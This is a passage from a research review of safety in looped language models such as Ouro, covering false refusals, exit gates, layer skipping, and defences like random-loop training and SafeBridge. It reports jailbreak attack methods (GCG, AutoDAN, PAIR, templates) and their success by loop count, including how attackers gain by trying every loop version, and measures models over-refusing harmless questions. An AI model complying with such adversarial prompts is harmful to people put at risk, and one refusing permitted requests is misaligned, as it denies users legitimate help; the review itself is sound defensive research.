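XSTest is the best match for the feedback hypothesis, but its results support the hypothesis only weakly. Ouro-1.4B refused 36 safe questions with one loop, 19 with two and 25 with four. The difference of 11 between one and four loops could easily be chance. Ouro-2.6B refused between 25 and 30 throughout. If later loops steadily corrected for misleading words, refusals should have kept falling, although the models already accepted most of these questions, which left little room for improvement.

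On the hard OR-Bench prompts, false refusals rose from 53 with one loop to 133 with four in Ouro-1.4B, and from 47 to 145 in Ouro-2.6B, increases far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues did not filter out garbled text, so some failed replies at one loop may have counted as non-refusals, but that cannot explain most of the increase. In the other study's tests, Ouro-2.6B wrote readable replies to over 90% of harmful prompts even with one loop, and the share for Ouro-1.4B rose only from 88% to 92% between two and four loops. Over that same range, Ouro-1.4B's refusals of OR-Bench prompts more than doubled.

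Extra loops may make the models more likely to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench includes borderline questions, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting, that further processing cannot settle. A model that refuses more of these questions has changed how it handles uncertainty, but it may be no better at recognizing which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues saw a similar split between recognition and refusal on these prompts in ordinary models.

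In Wang and colleagues' tests, compliance with harmful requests did not fall steadily as the loop count rose in either model. It peaked at two loops in Ouro-1.4B, possibly because many of the one-loop replies were too garbled to count as help. In Ouro-2.6B it rose from 21.7% at two loops to 29.6% at three. Azizi and colleagues also saw a small rise between two and three loops in Ouro-2.6B, from 9.0% to 11.7%, when they cut replies to equal length. Both of their figures are much lower than Wang and colleagues', but the two studies used different requests and judging models and treated garbled text differently. The trend that Zhu and colleagues found on HEx-PHI evidently doesn't hold for every set of harmful requests.

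These false-refusal figures measure behaviour, not whether the models understood the requests. A model may refuse the Python question because it misread "kill", or even though it understood the question. It may also answer without noticing that the wording could be alarming. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to train a probe on requests from other sources and test it after each loop on XSTest's safe questions and their unsafe counterparts.

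If loops improve the reading of misleading words, the probe's AUC should rise more on pairs of requests containing such words than on plain requests. If they affect only the decision to refuse, refusal rates should change while AUC stays about the same. The models and prompts needed to test this are publicly available, and Azizi and colleagues already had replies to 160 XSTest prompts at every loop count. However, no published probe result reports the misleading requests separately.

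## Letting the model choose how many loops to run

Ouro's exit gate is meant to let the model stop early on easy inputs and keep going on hard ones, as the brain does with hard images. For safety, the model would run few loops for a plain cooking question and more for an ambiguous request. The results so far are discouraging. The gate uses almost the same number of loops for harmful requests as for harmless ones, and even a perfect harm detector would help little in choosing how many to run.

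### How an exit gate works

After loop k, the gate takes the hidden state and gives a probability q(k) of stopping there, assuming the model has not stopped already. To stop at loop k, the model must first get through every earlier loop without stopping, so the overall chance of stopping there is

p(k) = (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(k − 1)) × q(k).

Suppose the model has a limit of four loops and the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three. All the remaining probability then goes to the fourth loop.

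| Loop | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping if it does | Overall chance of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1 (forced) | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The average is 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.08 = 2.28 loops.

The operator sets a threshold, and Ouro stops at the first loop where the running total reaches it, rather than at random. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 gives two loops, 0.9 gives three and 0.95 gives all four. The average of 2.28 therefore doesn't show how many loops the model will run.

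A model can run many more loops than the average its gate predicts. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, give an example in which the average is 3.7 loops out of a possible eight, but a model with a threshold of 0.9 runs all eight because 18% of the probability falls on the last loop. They also trained looped models, some on a weighted mixture of the hidden states from every loop. The gates in those models predicted fewer than four loops on average, but the models ran between 7.6 and 7.9.

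Exit gates are older than looped language models. Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, adds up the stopping probabilities from each step and stops when the total reaches a threshold. Its training includes a small penalty for every extra step. PonderNet, from 2021, scores the network's answer at every step and weights each score by the probability of stopping there.

### What Ouro's gate learns

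Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the language model and used it to weight each loop's prediction. Later loops predict better, so they receive more weight, which gives them more training and then still more weight. To counter this drift towards the last loop, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the weight across loops.

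In the second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had reduced the error in predicting the next token. If I is that improvement (or zero if the error rose), the gate's target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 (I − 0.005)),

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, so the gate learns to continue. No improvement gives 0.44, so even then the gate learns to stop only slightly more often than not. That may be part of the reason why, as Olszowiec and colleagues found, Ouro's gate stops three to four loops after the answer token has settled.

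None of these targets refers to harm. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the gate at "a" is trained on whether looping improves the prediction of "Python", which has little to do with whether the request is dangerous. The target could depend on whether the model should refuse only at the end of the prompt, where the next token begins the reply.

### Loops spent on harmful and harmless prompts

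Azizi and colleagues also ran their prompts through three Ouro models with the gates switched on, at several thresholds. The average loop counts for harmful and harmless prompts never differed by more than 0.058. The largest difference was in Ouro-1.4B, which averaged 2.43 loops for harmful prompts and 2.37 for harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking sometimes used slightly more loops for the harmless prompts.

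This shows that the gate does not respond to harm, but it could still respond to uncertainty. Suppose half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones are hard to interpret, and the gate uses three loops for those and two for the rest. Harmful and harmless prompts would both average 2.5 loops, even though the gate was giving harder prompts more loops, as its designers hoped. To check this, researchers would have to compare the gate's behaviour on misleadingly worded prompts and plain ones, which the study doesn't report separately.

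One result suggests that the gate sometimes gives more loops to the prompts that benefit from them. At the lowest threshold, Ouro-1.4B averaged about 1.85 loops and had a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.712 when every prompt got four loops and 0.534 when every prompt got two. (These figures include garbled replies, so they differ slightly from those given earlier for filtered text.) In the other two models, the gate did about as well as a fixed loop count with the same average compute, or slightly worse.

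Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether a gate assigns loops well, though only for predicting ordinary text. In a small model, they shuffled the gate's loop counts among the tokens, which kept the total computation the same. Prediction error rose by 0.7%. The gate had therefore assigned more loops to tokens that needed them, but the benefit was small.

An operator may also save less computation than the average loop count suggests. When a server processes many texts together, each step lasts until the slowest token has finished. In Ouro-2.6B, at a threshold that preserved quality, tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, but a batch of 32 tokens skipped only about 1%. Pagadala (2026) points out in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that Ouro's released code saves no computation, because it runs every loop and then selects which one to use for the answer.

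### The best possible choice for each prompt

Azizi and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect choice of loop count would work. They already had each model's replies to every prompt at one, two, three and four loops. They simulated an "oracle" that used all four outcomes to pick the lowest loop count that gave the right one, meaning a refusal for a harmful prompt and an answer for a harmless one. On Ouro-1.4B, the oracle reached a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops. On the two Thinking models, it reached 0.932 and 0.918.

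Azizi and colleagues take this to mean that a large gain is possible in principle, though they note that nobody could deploy such an oracle. Even a gain in principle is doubtful, because the oracle can pick from four attempts at every prompt. A model that ignored the prompt and refused at random half the time, independently at each loop count, would have a true refusal gap of zero. But at least one of its four attempts would be right 93.75% of the time, so the oracle would refuse 93.75% of harmful prompts and only 6.25% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.875.

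Unlike coin tosses, Ouro's outcomes at different loop counts are surely related. But a reply can still change for reasons unrelated to how well the model understood the request, and the oracle counts every lucky change as a success. It also counts a garbled reply to a harmless prompt as an answer, as long as the reply doesn't look like a refusal. A fairer estimate would choose each prompt's loop count from one set of sampled replies and score that choice on a second set for the same prompt. This would remove the gains that come from luck and keep those from prompts that really need a particular number of loops.

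### Thinking longer about suspected harm

A more practical rule would run a harm detector on each request and use extra loops on those it flags. Azizi and colleagues simulated an ideal version. They gave the router each prompt's correct label, harmful or harmless, and no other information about the prompt. The router used one loop count for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones.

On Ouro-1.4B, the router's refusal gap ranged from 0.060 below to 0.111 above that of a simpler method that had the same budget but ignored the label. The largest gain came with a budget of 1.5 loops, where the gap rose from 0.323 to 0.434, still well below the gap when every prompt gets two loops. When the budget allowed all four loops, using the label raised the gap only from 0.712 to 0.727. The router could do worse than the simpler method because it had to give all prompts of one kind the same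 number of loops, while the simpler method could split prompts between two loop counts to use up its budget.

A perfect detector therefore adds little, because some failures remain even when every harmful prompt gets four loops. The rule can still save computation. In the filtered results reported earlier, Ouro-1.4B refuses 88.7% of harmful prompts with four loops and 15.1% of harmless prompts with two. Combining these settings gives a refusal gap of 0.736, compared with 0.737 when every prompt gets four loops. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, the average number of loops per request would fall from 4 to 2.06.

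With a real detector, the saving would carry a risk, because any harmful request it missed would get only two loops. Ouro-1.4B helps with three times as many harmful requests at two loops as at four. The missed requests are also likely to be the less obvious ones. If the detector is confident that a request is harmful, the system can refuse without running any more loops.

Extra loops make more sense when it is unclear after the first loop whether a request is harmful. A probe could score each request at that point, and the model could continue only if the score was close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. The router experiment doesn't test this rule, because a request's true label doesn't show how hard the request is to judge. The rule would work best on requests that more processing can settle, but it would also run extra loops on underdetermined requests, which more processing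 cannot settle. Ouro's refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts more than doubled between one loop and four, so the rule might simply make the model refuse more borderline requests.

### Learned gates and simple confidence rules

Another measure of doubt is the model's confidence in its own prediction. The model stops looping once its top-ranked answer has a high enough probability, or once its prediction no longer changes between loops. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared such rules with learned gates.

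They first trained small looped models on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations, where the number of operations clearly measures difficulty. They trained some models together with a gate and others without one. For those without a gate, training gave each loop a fixed weight, with early loops counting most. These models stopped when the best answer was far enough ahead of the second best, and needed an average of 1.38 loops to reach 95% accuracy and about 1.55 to reach 99%. Models with the simplest kind of gate and the same preference for early loops needed 2.80 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

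The gates did respond to difficulty, giving harder problems a higher chance of stopping late. The trouble seems to have come from training the gate and the model together. When Popescu and colleagues trained a gate on top of a frozen model that had learned without one, the gate worked well. When they did the same with a model that had learned alongside a gate, the new gate was no better than the old one. They conclude that a gate can damage the model's hidden states during training, because it decides how much each loop has to learn.

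In these models, uncertainty lasted for more loops on harder problems. The feedback hypothesis would predict the same behaviour for unclear requests. But arithmetic may be an unusually favourable case. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such pattern when they tested looped language models on maths problems of increasing difficulty.

The comparison was much closer on Ouro itself. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with the best simple rule for two model sizes on six multiple-choice benchmarks, making 12 comparisons. The simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer loops in seven and did both in three. Many of the differences were small. On MMLU, for example, Ouro-2.6B scored 74.4% with its gate and 74.7% with a confidence rule, using 3.3 loops either way.

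Pagadala trained a probe to predict whether Ouro-1.4B's answer would change in later loops and compared it with Ouro's gate on 8,517 questions. The probe saved more loops than the gate when the thresholds were set to meet a strict limit on lost accuracy, but fewer under a looser version of the limit. It was also not clearly better than measuring how much the prediction had changed since the last loop. On one of two unfamiliar benchmarks, the probe stopped too early and lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, more than three times the permitted loss. A stopping rule tuned on ordinary questions could stop too early on harmful requests too.

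None of these comparisons includes safety tests, where confidence rules have an obvious weakness. If Ouro misinterprets a request in the first loop but produces a high-confidence reply, the rule will stop it before later loops can correct the mistake. Stopping early matters most for the first word of the reply, because much of the processing that turns recognised harm into a refusal happens in later loops.

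### Skipping layers in an ordinary model

Ordinary transformers can also vary their computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. *SafeDepth* measures how this affects the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model. Two existing methods, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, learn which layers to skip while trying to preserve text quality. The paper's own method, also called SafeDepth, adds safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

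| Method | Unsafe: WildJailbreak | Unsafe: HarmBench | Unsafe: JailbreakBench adversarial prompts | Refused: XSTest safe questions | Refused: harmless WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8.33% | 3.77% | 4.50% | 4.40% | 21.88% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 11.95% | 41.00% | 12.00% | 5.47% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 11.95% | 34.50% | 12.00% | 7.81% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 5.72% | 21.00% | 4.00% | 8.59% |

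With FlexiDepth, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose fivefold, while the model kept most of its ability on other tasks. Its score on grade-school maths, for example, fell only from 70.4% to 65.7%. False refusals on XSTest also nearly tripled, so the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on those sets, and not simply more willing to answer. But on WildJailbreak's harmless requests, false refusals fell from 21.88% to 5.47%, so part of the rise in unsafe answers there probably reflects a greater willingness to answer.

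The researchers then restored the layers that FlexiDepth had skipped while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or both. Restoring them only for the prompt cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 9.6%, whereas restoring them only for the answer cut the rate to 36.4%. Most of the increase in unsafe answers therefore came from reading the request with too few layers. But restoring the layers only for the prompt also raised false refusals on XSTest to 27.6%. Restoring them in both phases gave 7.6% unsafe answers and 7.2% false refusals.

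Safety also depends on which layers the model runs, not only how many. The researchers restored skipped layers one at a time on a set of WildJailbreak prompts where FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers 50% of the time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut that rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, restoring layer 32 made no difference, and restoring certain other layers made answers less safe. Each change added the same amount of computation. This is a problem for any rule that assumes more processing is always safer, although restoring a skipped layer differs from running a complete block again.

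### Training the choice on safety

Unlike Ouro's gate, SafeDepth uses harm as a training signal. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small router that decides, for each token, whether to run or skip each layer. When the model skips a layer, a small substitute component adjusts the hidden state instead. The router first learns to save computation while preserving the model's predictions.

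The second stage starts from unsafe answers. The researchers change the router's decision at one layer for the whole prompt, either running a skipped layer or skipping an active one, and have the model answer again. If the new answer is safe, they look for individual tokens where the same change is enough. They then train the router to prefer the changes that worked, and include examples of harmless requests to keep the model from refusing too much.

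Adding this stage to the same design reduced unsafe answers to harmful WildJailbreak requests from 46.80% to 30.21%, and refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 15.20% to 4.00%. It used only about 5% more computation on a fixed set of requests, so the improvement must come mainly from which layers the model runs. Both kinds of error fell, so the router was not just making the model more cautious.

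SafeDepth's advantage over FlexiDepth on WildJailbreak could be partly chance. The percentages match a test of 96 harmful requests, with 40 unsafe answers from FlexiDepth and 29 from SafeDepth. SafeDepth may also have benefited from training on other WildJailbreak requests. But it gave fewer unsafe answers than FlexiDepth on all five sets of harmful requests in the study, including four it had not trained on.

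The full model was still safer than SafeDepth on all five. On WildJailbreak, it gave unsafe answers to 8.33% of harmful requests, compared with SafeDepth's 30.21%. Some of that safety came from general caution, since the full model also refused 21.88% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, while SafeDepth refused 8.59%. On XSTest's 250 harmless but misleadingly worded questions, the full model refused 11 and SafeDepth refused 10. An operator who can run every layer would therefore gain little on such questions by switching to SafeDepth. On WildJailbreak, the switch would mean fewer refusals of harmless requests but many more unsafe answers.

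SafeDepth used about 30% less computation than the full model on maths problems but about 35% more on harmful WildJailbreak requests. The full model usually refused those requests, and refusals are short, so its replies averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth.

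## Adversarial prompts and safety training at every loop count

An adversarial prompt is a harmful request that someone has altered to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. The alteration is meant to give the model a misleading first impression. In the largest test so far, on the Ouro models, adversarial prompts worked more often as the loop count rose, the opposite of what we would expect if later loops corrected misleading impressions. Two new safety training methods make looped models safer across loop counts, but both can increase false refusals.

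### Attack success at each loop count

Wang and colleagues took harmful requests from four test sets and altered them with three automated attack methods (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). They built separate adversarial prompts against Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B at each loop count from one to four, then tried every prompt at all four counts. On average, Ouro-1.4B gave harmful help in response to these prompts 50.44% of the time, and Ouro-2.6B did so 65.66% of the time. Both models gave harmful help about 30% of the time when the same requests were unaltered.

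| Model | Requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B | Adversarial | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Adversarial | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

The attack success rate on plain requests was lower at four loops than at one, though it did not fall steadily. On adversarial prompts, going from one loop to four doubled the success rate in Ouro-1.4B and raised it by about half in Ouro-2.6B. Altering the wording raised the success rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points at one loop, but by 37 to 43 points at four.

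Garbled replies at one loop may account for some of this increase in Ouro-1.4B, but they explain little of the rise from two loops to four.

The one-loop model may also look more resistant than it is because each adversarial figure averages over prompts built against all four loop counts. Ouro-1.4B's refusal direction after one loop is quite different from its direction after four, while the directions after three and four loops are almost identical. Prompts built against the higher loop counts may therefore work well across those counts but badly on a single loop.

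Azizi and colleagues got a different result with three ready-made templates that they did not tailor to the model. With the strongest template, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking helped with 83.0% of harmful requests at one loop and 71.7% at four. Without a template, it helped with 44.7% at one loop and 8.0% at four. If we assume that the template never makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise have helped with, then at both loop counts it got the model to help with about 69% of the requests it would not otherwise have helped with. By this measure, the extra loops did not change the model's resistance to the template.

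The same calculation on Wang and colleagues' figures gives 5% at one loop and 49% at four for Ouro-1.4B, and 12% and 60% for Ouro-2.6B. The two studies' results may differ because one used prompts tailored to the models, or because one tested base models and the other a Thinking model. Neither result suggests that later loops help the models recognize misleading wording.

It is less clear what goes wrong in the later loops. The model might stop detecting the harm, or it might detect the harm but fail to refuse. In ordinary models, Liu and colleagues found that one class of adversarial prompts reduced refusals far more than it reduced probe performance, which points to the second explanation. Neither Ouro study reports probe results on adversarial prompts after each loop, so we don't know whether the same is true of looped models.

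### Prompts that work at other loop counts

Running a different number of loops from the one the attacker prepared for gives an operator limited protection. GCG prompts succeeded against Ouro-1.4B 74.1% of the time when the loop count matched and 54.6% when it didn't. For AutoDAN prompts against Ouro-2.6B, the mismatch made almost no difference (51.6% and 51.5%).

An attacker who doesn't know the loop count can also try all four versions of a prompt. With PAIR, at least one version succeeded for 97.7% of requests to Ouro-2.6B. Wang and colleagues do not compare this figure with the success rate of four prompts built against the same loop count, so it's hard to tell how much an attacker gains from the variety of loop counts rather than from the extra attempts.

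They also give an example from a safety-trained version of Ouro-2.6B, in which one adversarial prompt failed at one and three loops but succeeded at two and four. At four loops, the model outlined a plan, described it as unsafe and declined to help. The judging model classified this reply as harmful. Leaking a plan before refusing can do damage, but a success in these figures does not always mean that the model gave full help.

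### Random noise in the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether loops recover from a simpler disturbance. They added random noise to the hidden state where looping starts and measured how the replies changed. In Ouro, a carry loop, the starting state is the encoded prompt, so the noise damages the model's only copy of the request. They ran Ouro with six loops instead of its usual four.

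Noise as large as the starting state did little harm. When the noise was twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B's refusals on three sets of safety prompts fell from 73% to 25%, while the larger base model's fell only from 66% to 57%. When the noise was four times as large as the state, the Ouro models mostly produced broken text or fluent text on unrelated topics, because the noise had wiped out the request.

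When noise stopped Ouro-1.4B from refusing, the model usually did not give harmful help instead. The researchers took prompts that the model had refused without noise and examined the 73 replies that stayed on topic and did not refuse when the noise was twice the size of the state. Only 12 followed the harmful request, which is 4% of the 300 safety prompts. In 24 others, the model misread the prompt as a harmless request or invented one, and answered that. Another 25 began written reasoning but reached no answer before the length limit, and the remaining 12 were role-play or other text.

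The refusal rates are rough, since a reply counted as a refusal only if a standard phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 400 characters. This may explain why the same noise seemed to make Ouro-2.6B-Thinking safer. Its refusal rate rose from 21% to 59%, while the share of replies that opened with written reasoning fell from 97% to 15%. Without noise, many of its refusals may have come too late to be counted.

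The re-read loops were barely affected, even by noise 50 times the size of the starting state. Huginn refused 7% of the safety prompts both without noise and at the highest noise level. This is weak evidence that re-reading protects refusals, because Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo rarely refuse anything. At the two highest noise levels, Huginn lost 14 of 90 refusals but gained 15 on other prompts, so its average stayed about the same.

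The comparison also favours re-read loops because the noise is never added to the encoded prompt that they receive at every loop. A fairer test would add noise to that encoding, which an adversarial prompt also changes. Wang and colleagues attacked only Ouro, so their results don't show whether a re-read loop with good safety training would resist adversarial prompts any better.

Olszowiec and colleagues also tracked the difference between the noisy and clean hidden states across loops. In Ouro-2.6B, the difference after the last loop was 96% to 102% of its size after the first, and in Ouro-1.4B it grew by 5% to 9%. It grew nine- to tenfold in LoopUS, the other carry loop, and shrank by 2% to 29% in the re-read loops. Ouro's later loops therefore seem to leave random damage about the same size. The measurement is imperfect because the noisy and clean replies soon contain different words,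 which also makes the hidden states differ.

Noise does not always do more damage with each added loop. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a robot-control model that reasons by looping, and found that the model magnified input noise about 49-fold whether it ran 8 or 12 loops. If each loop had multiplied the noise by the factor the researchers estimated, the four extra loops would have doubled the noise. The damage also depends on the model's design. When researchers added noise to a loop's output before passing it back in, prediction error rose by 0.61 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information) for the design in *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), compared with 2.86 for the other looped model in the test.

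### Why noise is a poor stand-in for an adversary

Random noise spreads across all the numbers in a hidden state, so very little of it points in any particular direction. If the noise is s times the size of a state with n numbers, it typically moves the state along a given direction by about

s / √n

times the state's size. Ouro's hidden states have 2,048 numbers each. Noise twice the size of the state therefore moves it along, say, the refusal direction by about 2 / √2048 = 0.044, or 4% of its size. A change of the same total size aimed along that direction would move the state by 200%, about 45 times as far. One direction can matter a great deal, as Azizi and colleagues showed by removing the refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B.

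An attacker who can only write prompts cannot set the hidden state directly, so this comparison exaggerates what they can do. They can still choose wordings for their effect on the model, whereas noise is random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, compared random and adversarial changes in models that reason in hidden states instead of written text. Random changes to pictures reduced one model's accuracy on questions about them from 72% to 64%, while adversarial changes reduced it to 0.3%. The models were not looped transformers, however, and the test was not about safety.

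### Training at a randomly chosen loop

Standard safety training applies its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only to the model's output after the last loop. The loops share weights, so training also changes what the earlier loops do. But the loss doesn't measure whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones if it stops early.

Azizi and colleagues tried a simple remedy. For each training example, they picked a loop at random and applied the loss there. If ℓ(k) is the loss after loop k, standard training reduces ℓ(4), while random-loop training on average reduces

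[ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + ℓ(3) + ℓ(4)] / 4.

They trained Ouro-1.4B both ways on the same 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems.

| Training | Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 31.7% |
| Standard | 2 | 98.8% | 44.9% | 0.539 | 61.7% |
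| Standard | 4 | 97.7% | 23.6% | 0.741 | 80.0% |
| Random-loop | 1 | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 30.0% |
| Random-loop | 2 | 97.7% | 27.5% | 0.701 | 66.7% |
| Random-loop | 4 | 97.3% | 17.6% | 0.797 | 78.3% |

Both versions gave harmful help less than 1% of the time at one loop. The model with standard training did so by refusing nearly everything, while the model with random-loop training kept more of its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Across three runs of each kind of training, the one-loop refusal gap averaged 0.430 with random-loop training and 0.066 with standard training, and the ranges did not overlap.

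With four loops, maths accuracy after random-loop training was 78.3%, the same as in the released model. Over the three runs it averaged 75.0%. That average is below the released model's score by four of the 120 test problems, so the training may have reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

Random-loop training increased false refusals. At one loop, the model refused 58.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 40.0% for the released model. At two loops, the figures were 27.5% and 15.1%. Azizi and colleagues tried to reduce these refusals by training on 700 additional harmless prompts that look harmful. With garbled replies included, this lowered the one-loop rate from 49.5% to 46.5%. Using 700 ordinary instructions instead lowered it to 42.5%, so the reduction did not depend on the prompts looking harmful.

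Standard training and random-loop training both greatly reduced the success of two adversarial templates that were absent from the training data. Standard training did slightly better, so resistance to attacks is not the main benefit of random-loop training. With the stronger template, harmful compliance at the worst loop count fell from 72.1% to 15.5% after standard training and to 23.3% after random-loop training.

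Results on Huginn, a re-read loop, are also less clear than those on Ouro. With four loops, harmful compliance was 4.0% after random-loop training and 19.4% after standard training. But the refusal gap was smaller after random-loop training (0.379 compared with 0.453), so the training made Huginn more cautious without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests. The gap was also smaller at 8, 16 and 32 loops. It was larger only at one and two loops, where most of the standard version's replies were garbled.

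Wang and colleagues tried a similar method and reported no benefit. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, and averaged its loss over all four loops. Adversarial prompts then succeeded against Ouro-1.4B 21.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% after ordinary DPO. This result is compatible with that of Azizi and colleagues, whose method reduced refusals of harmless requests at low loop counts. The averaged version of DPO may have done the same, but Wang and colleagues do not report its rate of false refusals.

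### Carrying an earlier judgment forward

Ordinary safety training can leave a model much safer at one loop count than at another. After DPO, adversarial prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against Ouro-1.4B at two loops, but 35.4% of the time at four. Wang and colleagues designed SafeBridge, which changes both the model and its training, to stop later loops from undoing a safe response.

The first change adds a small adjustment after every layer in loops two, three and four. The model scales and shifts each number in the hidden state by learned amounts that differ between loops, so training can correct the fourth loop without changing the second in the same way.

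The second change is the bridge, which adds the hidden state from the end of loop two to the output of later loops. If z(k) is the usual output of loop k, the new state is

h(k) = norm( z(k) + g(k) × h(2) ),

where norm rescales the result and g(k) holds a learned weight between −1 and 1 for each number in the state. All these weights start at zero, so the bridge has no effect until training turns it on. In Ouro-1.4B it runs to loops three and four, and in Ouro-2.6B only to loop three. The adjustments and the bridge together add about 0.02% to the number of parameters.

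The training uses pairs of replies labelled safe or unsafe. A reply's safety score, q(k), rises when training makes a safe reply more likely after loop k or an unsafe one less likely. Besides rewarding high scores and giving extra weight to the loops that do worst, the loss includes a penalty close to

max(0, q(k) − q(k+1)).

The penalty is about 0.6 if the score drops from 1.5 after loop two to 0.9 after loop three, and close to zero if the score rises.

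SafeBridge reduced the average success rate of adversarial prompts to 4.56% in Ouro-1.4B and 9.85% in Ouro-2.6B, compared with 21.06% and 44.93% after DPO. At four loops, the models with SafeBridge scored slightly higher on maths and general knowledge than the released models. An attacker who tried all four versions of each prompt still succeeded on about a quarter of requests to Ouro-2.6B.

These figures probably overstate how well SafeBridge would resist a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues built one set of adversarial prompts for each model size and reused it on every trained version, so they did not tailor the prompts to SafeBridge. Several defences for image networks looked strong until Croce and colleagues attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. The comparison with DPO is fairer, since both methods were tested on the same prompts.

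The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and retested Ouro-1.4B on JailbreakBench. They counted reversals, in which the same adversarial prompt got a safe reply at one loop count and a harmful reply at the next. With the full method, 44 of 2,400 comparisons (1.83%) were reversals. Removing the bridge raised this to 172 (7.17%), the largest increase from any single removal. Removing the part of the loss that uses the safety labels had a larger effect on attack success, raising the average rate from 4.4% to 20.8%, compared with 7.7% without the bridge.

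The bridge does the opposite of what the feedback hypothesis proposes. It protects the earlier judgment from later revision, and the earlier judgment is the better one here, at least on adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a harmful reply became safe with another loop, so the reversals alone cannot show whether extra loops do more harm than good.

### The cost in false refusals

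The second loop looks safe partly because it refuses so much. The table compares DPO and SafeBridge on Ouro-1.4B.

| Loops | Adversarial success, DPO | Adversarial success, SafeBridge | Safe XSTest questions refused, DPO | Safe XSTest questions refused, SafeBridge | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused, DPO | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused, SafeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 12.1% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
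| 2 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 63.2% | 51.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 14.1% |

At two loops, the SafeBridge model refused 51.6% of XSTest's safe questions, which are harmless but contain an alarming word, compared with 7.6% for the released model. An operator who halved the loop count to save money would therefore get a model that resists these attacks but refuses about half of such questions. The SafeBridge version of Ouro-2.6B refused 20.8% of the safe questions at two loops.

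False refusals are much less of a problem at four loops. There, SafeBridge cut the success rate of adversarial prompts against Ouro-1.4B from 61.1% to 4.2%. False refusals fell from 10.0% to 6.0% on XSTest and rose from 10.1% to 14.1% on OR-Bench. In Ouro-2.6B, the adversarial success rate fell from 71.5% to 8.3%, and false refusals were slightly lower than in the released model on both benchmarks.

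The change between two and four loops offers some support for the original hypothesis. With DPO, the later loops removed nearly all the unnecessary refusals on XSTest but also let through many more adversarial prompts, as if the model had become more willing to answer. With SafeBridge, they removed most of the unnecessary refusals and kept nearly all the necessary ones, as we would expect if later loops corrected misread words.

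However, the way the researchers measured false refusals may have exaggerated the improvement. Before applying either method, they trained the models to plan an answer and check it before replying, so a refusal can come late in the text. They cut off replies to the harmless questions after 128 tokens, compared with 512 for harmful requests, so they may have missed some late refusals at four loops.

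## Written reasoning compared with hidden loops

An ordinary transformer already has one feedback path, because each token it produces at its last layer goes back in at its first. When a model writes out reasoning before it replies, its early layers can therefore use results that its late layers computed. This makes written reasoning the obvious alternative to loops and feedback connections. In guard models, written and hidden reasoning label harmful prompts about equally well. Written reasoning is slower for short answers, but people can read it.

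### What a written token carries

A model asked "How do I kill a Python process?" might first write "The user wants to stop a program." These words come after the whole request, and each has its own hidden state, so the right reading is available even at layer 1. A loop reprocesses the existing tokens without adding new ones, and the hidden state at "kill" still has no access to "Python", which comes later.

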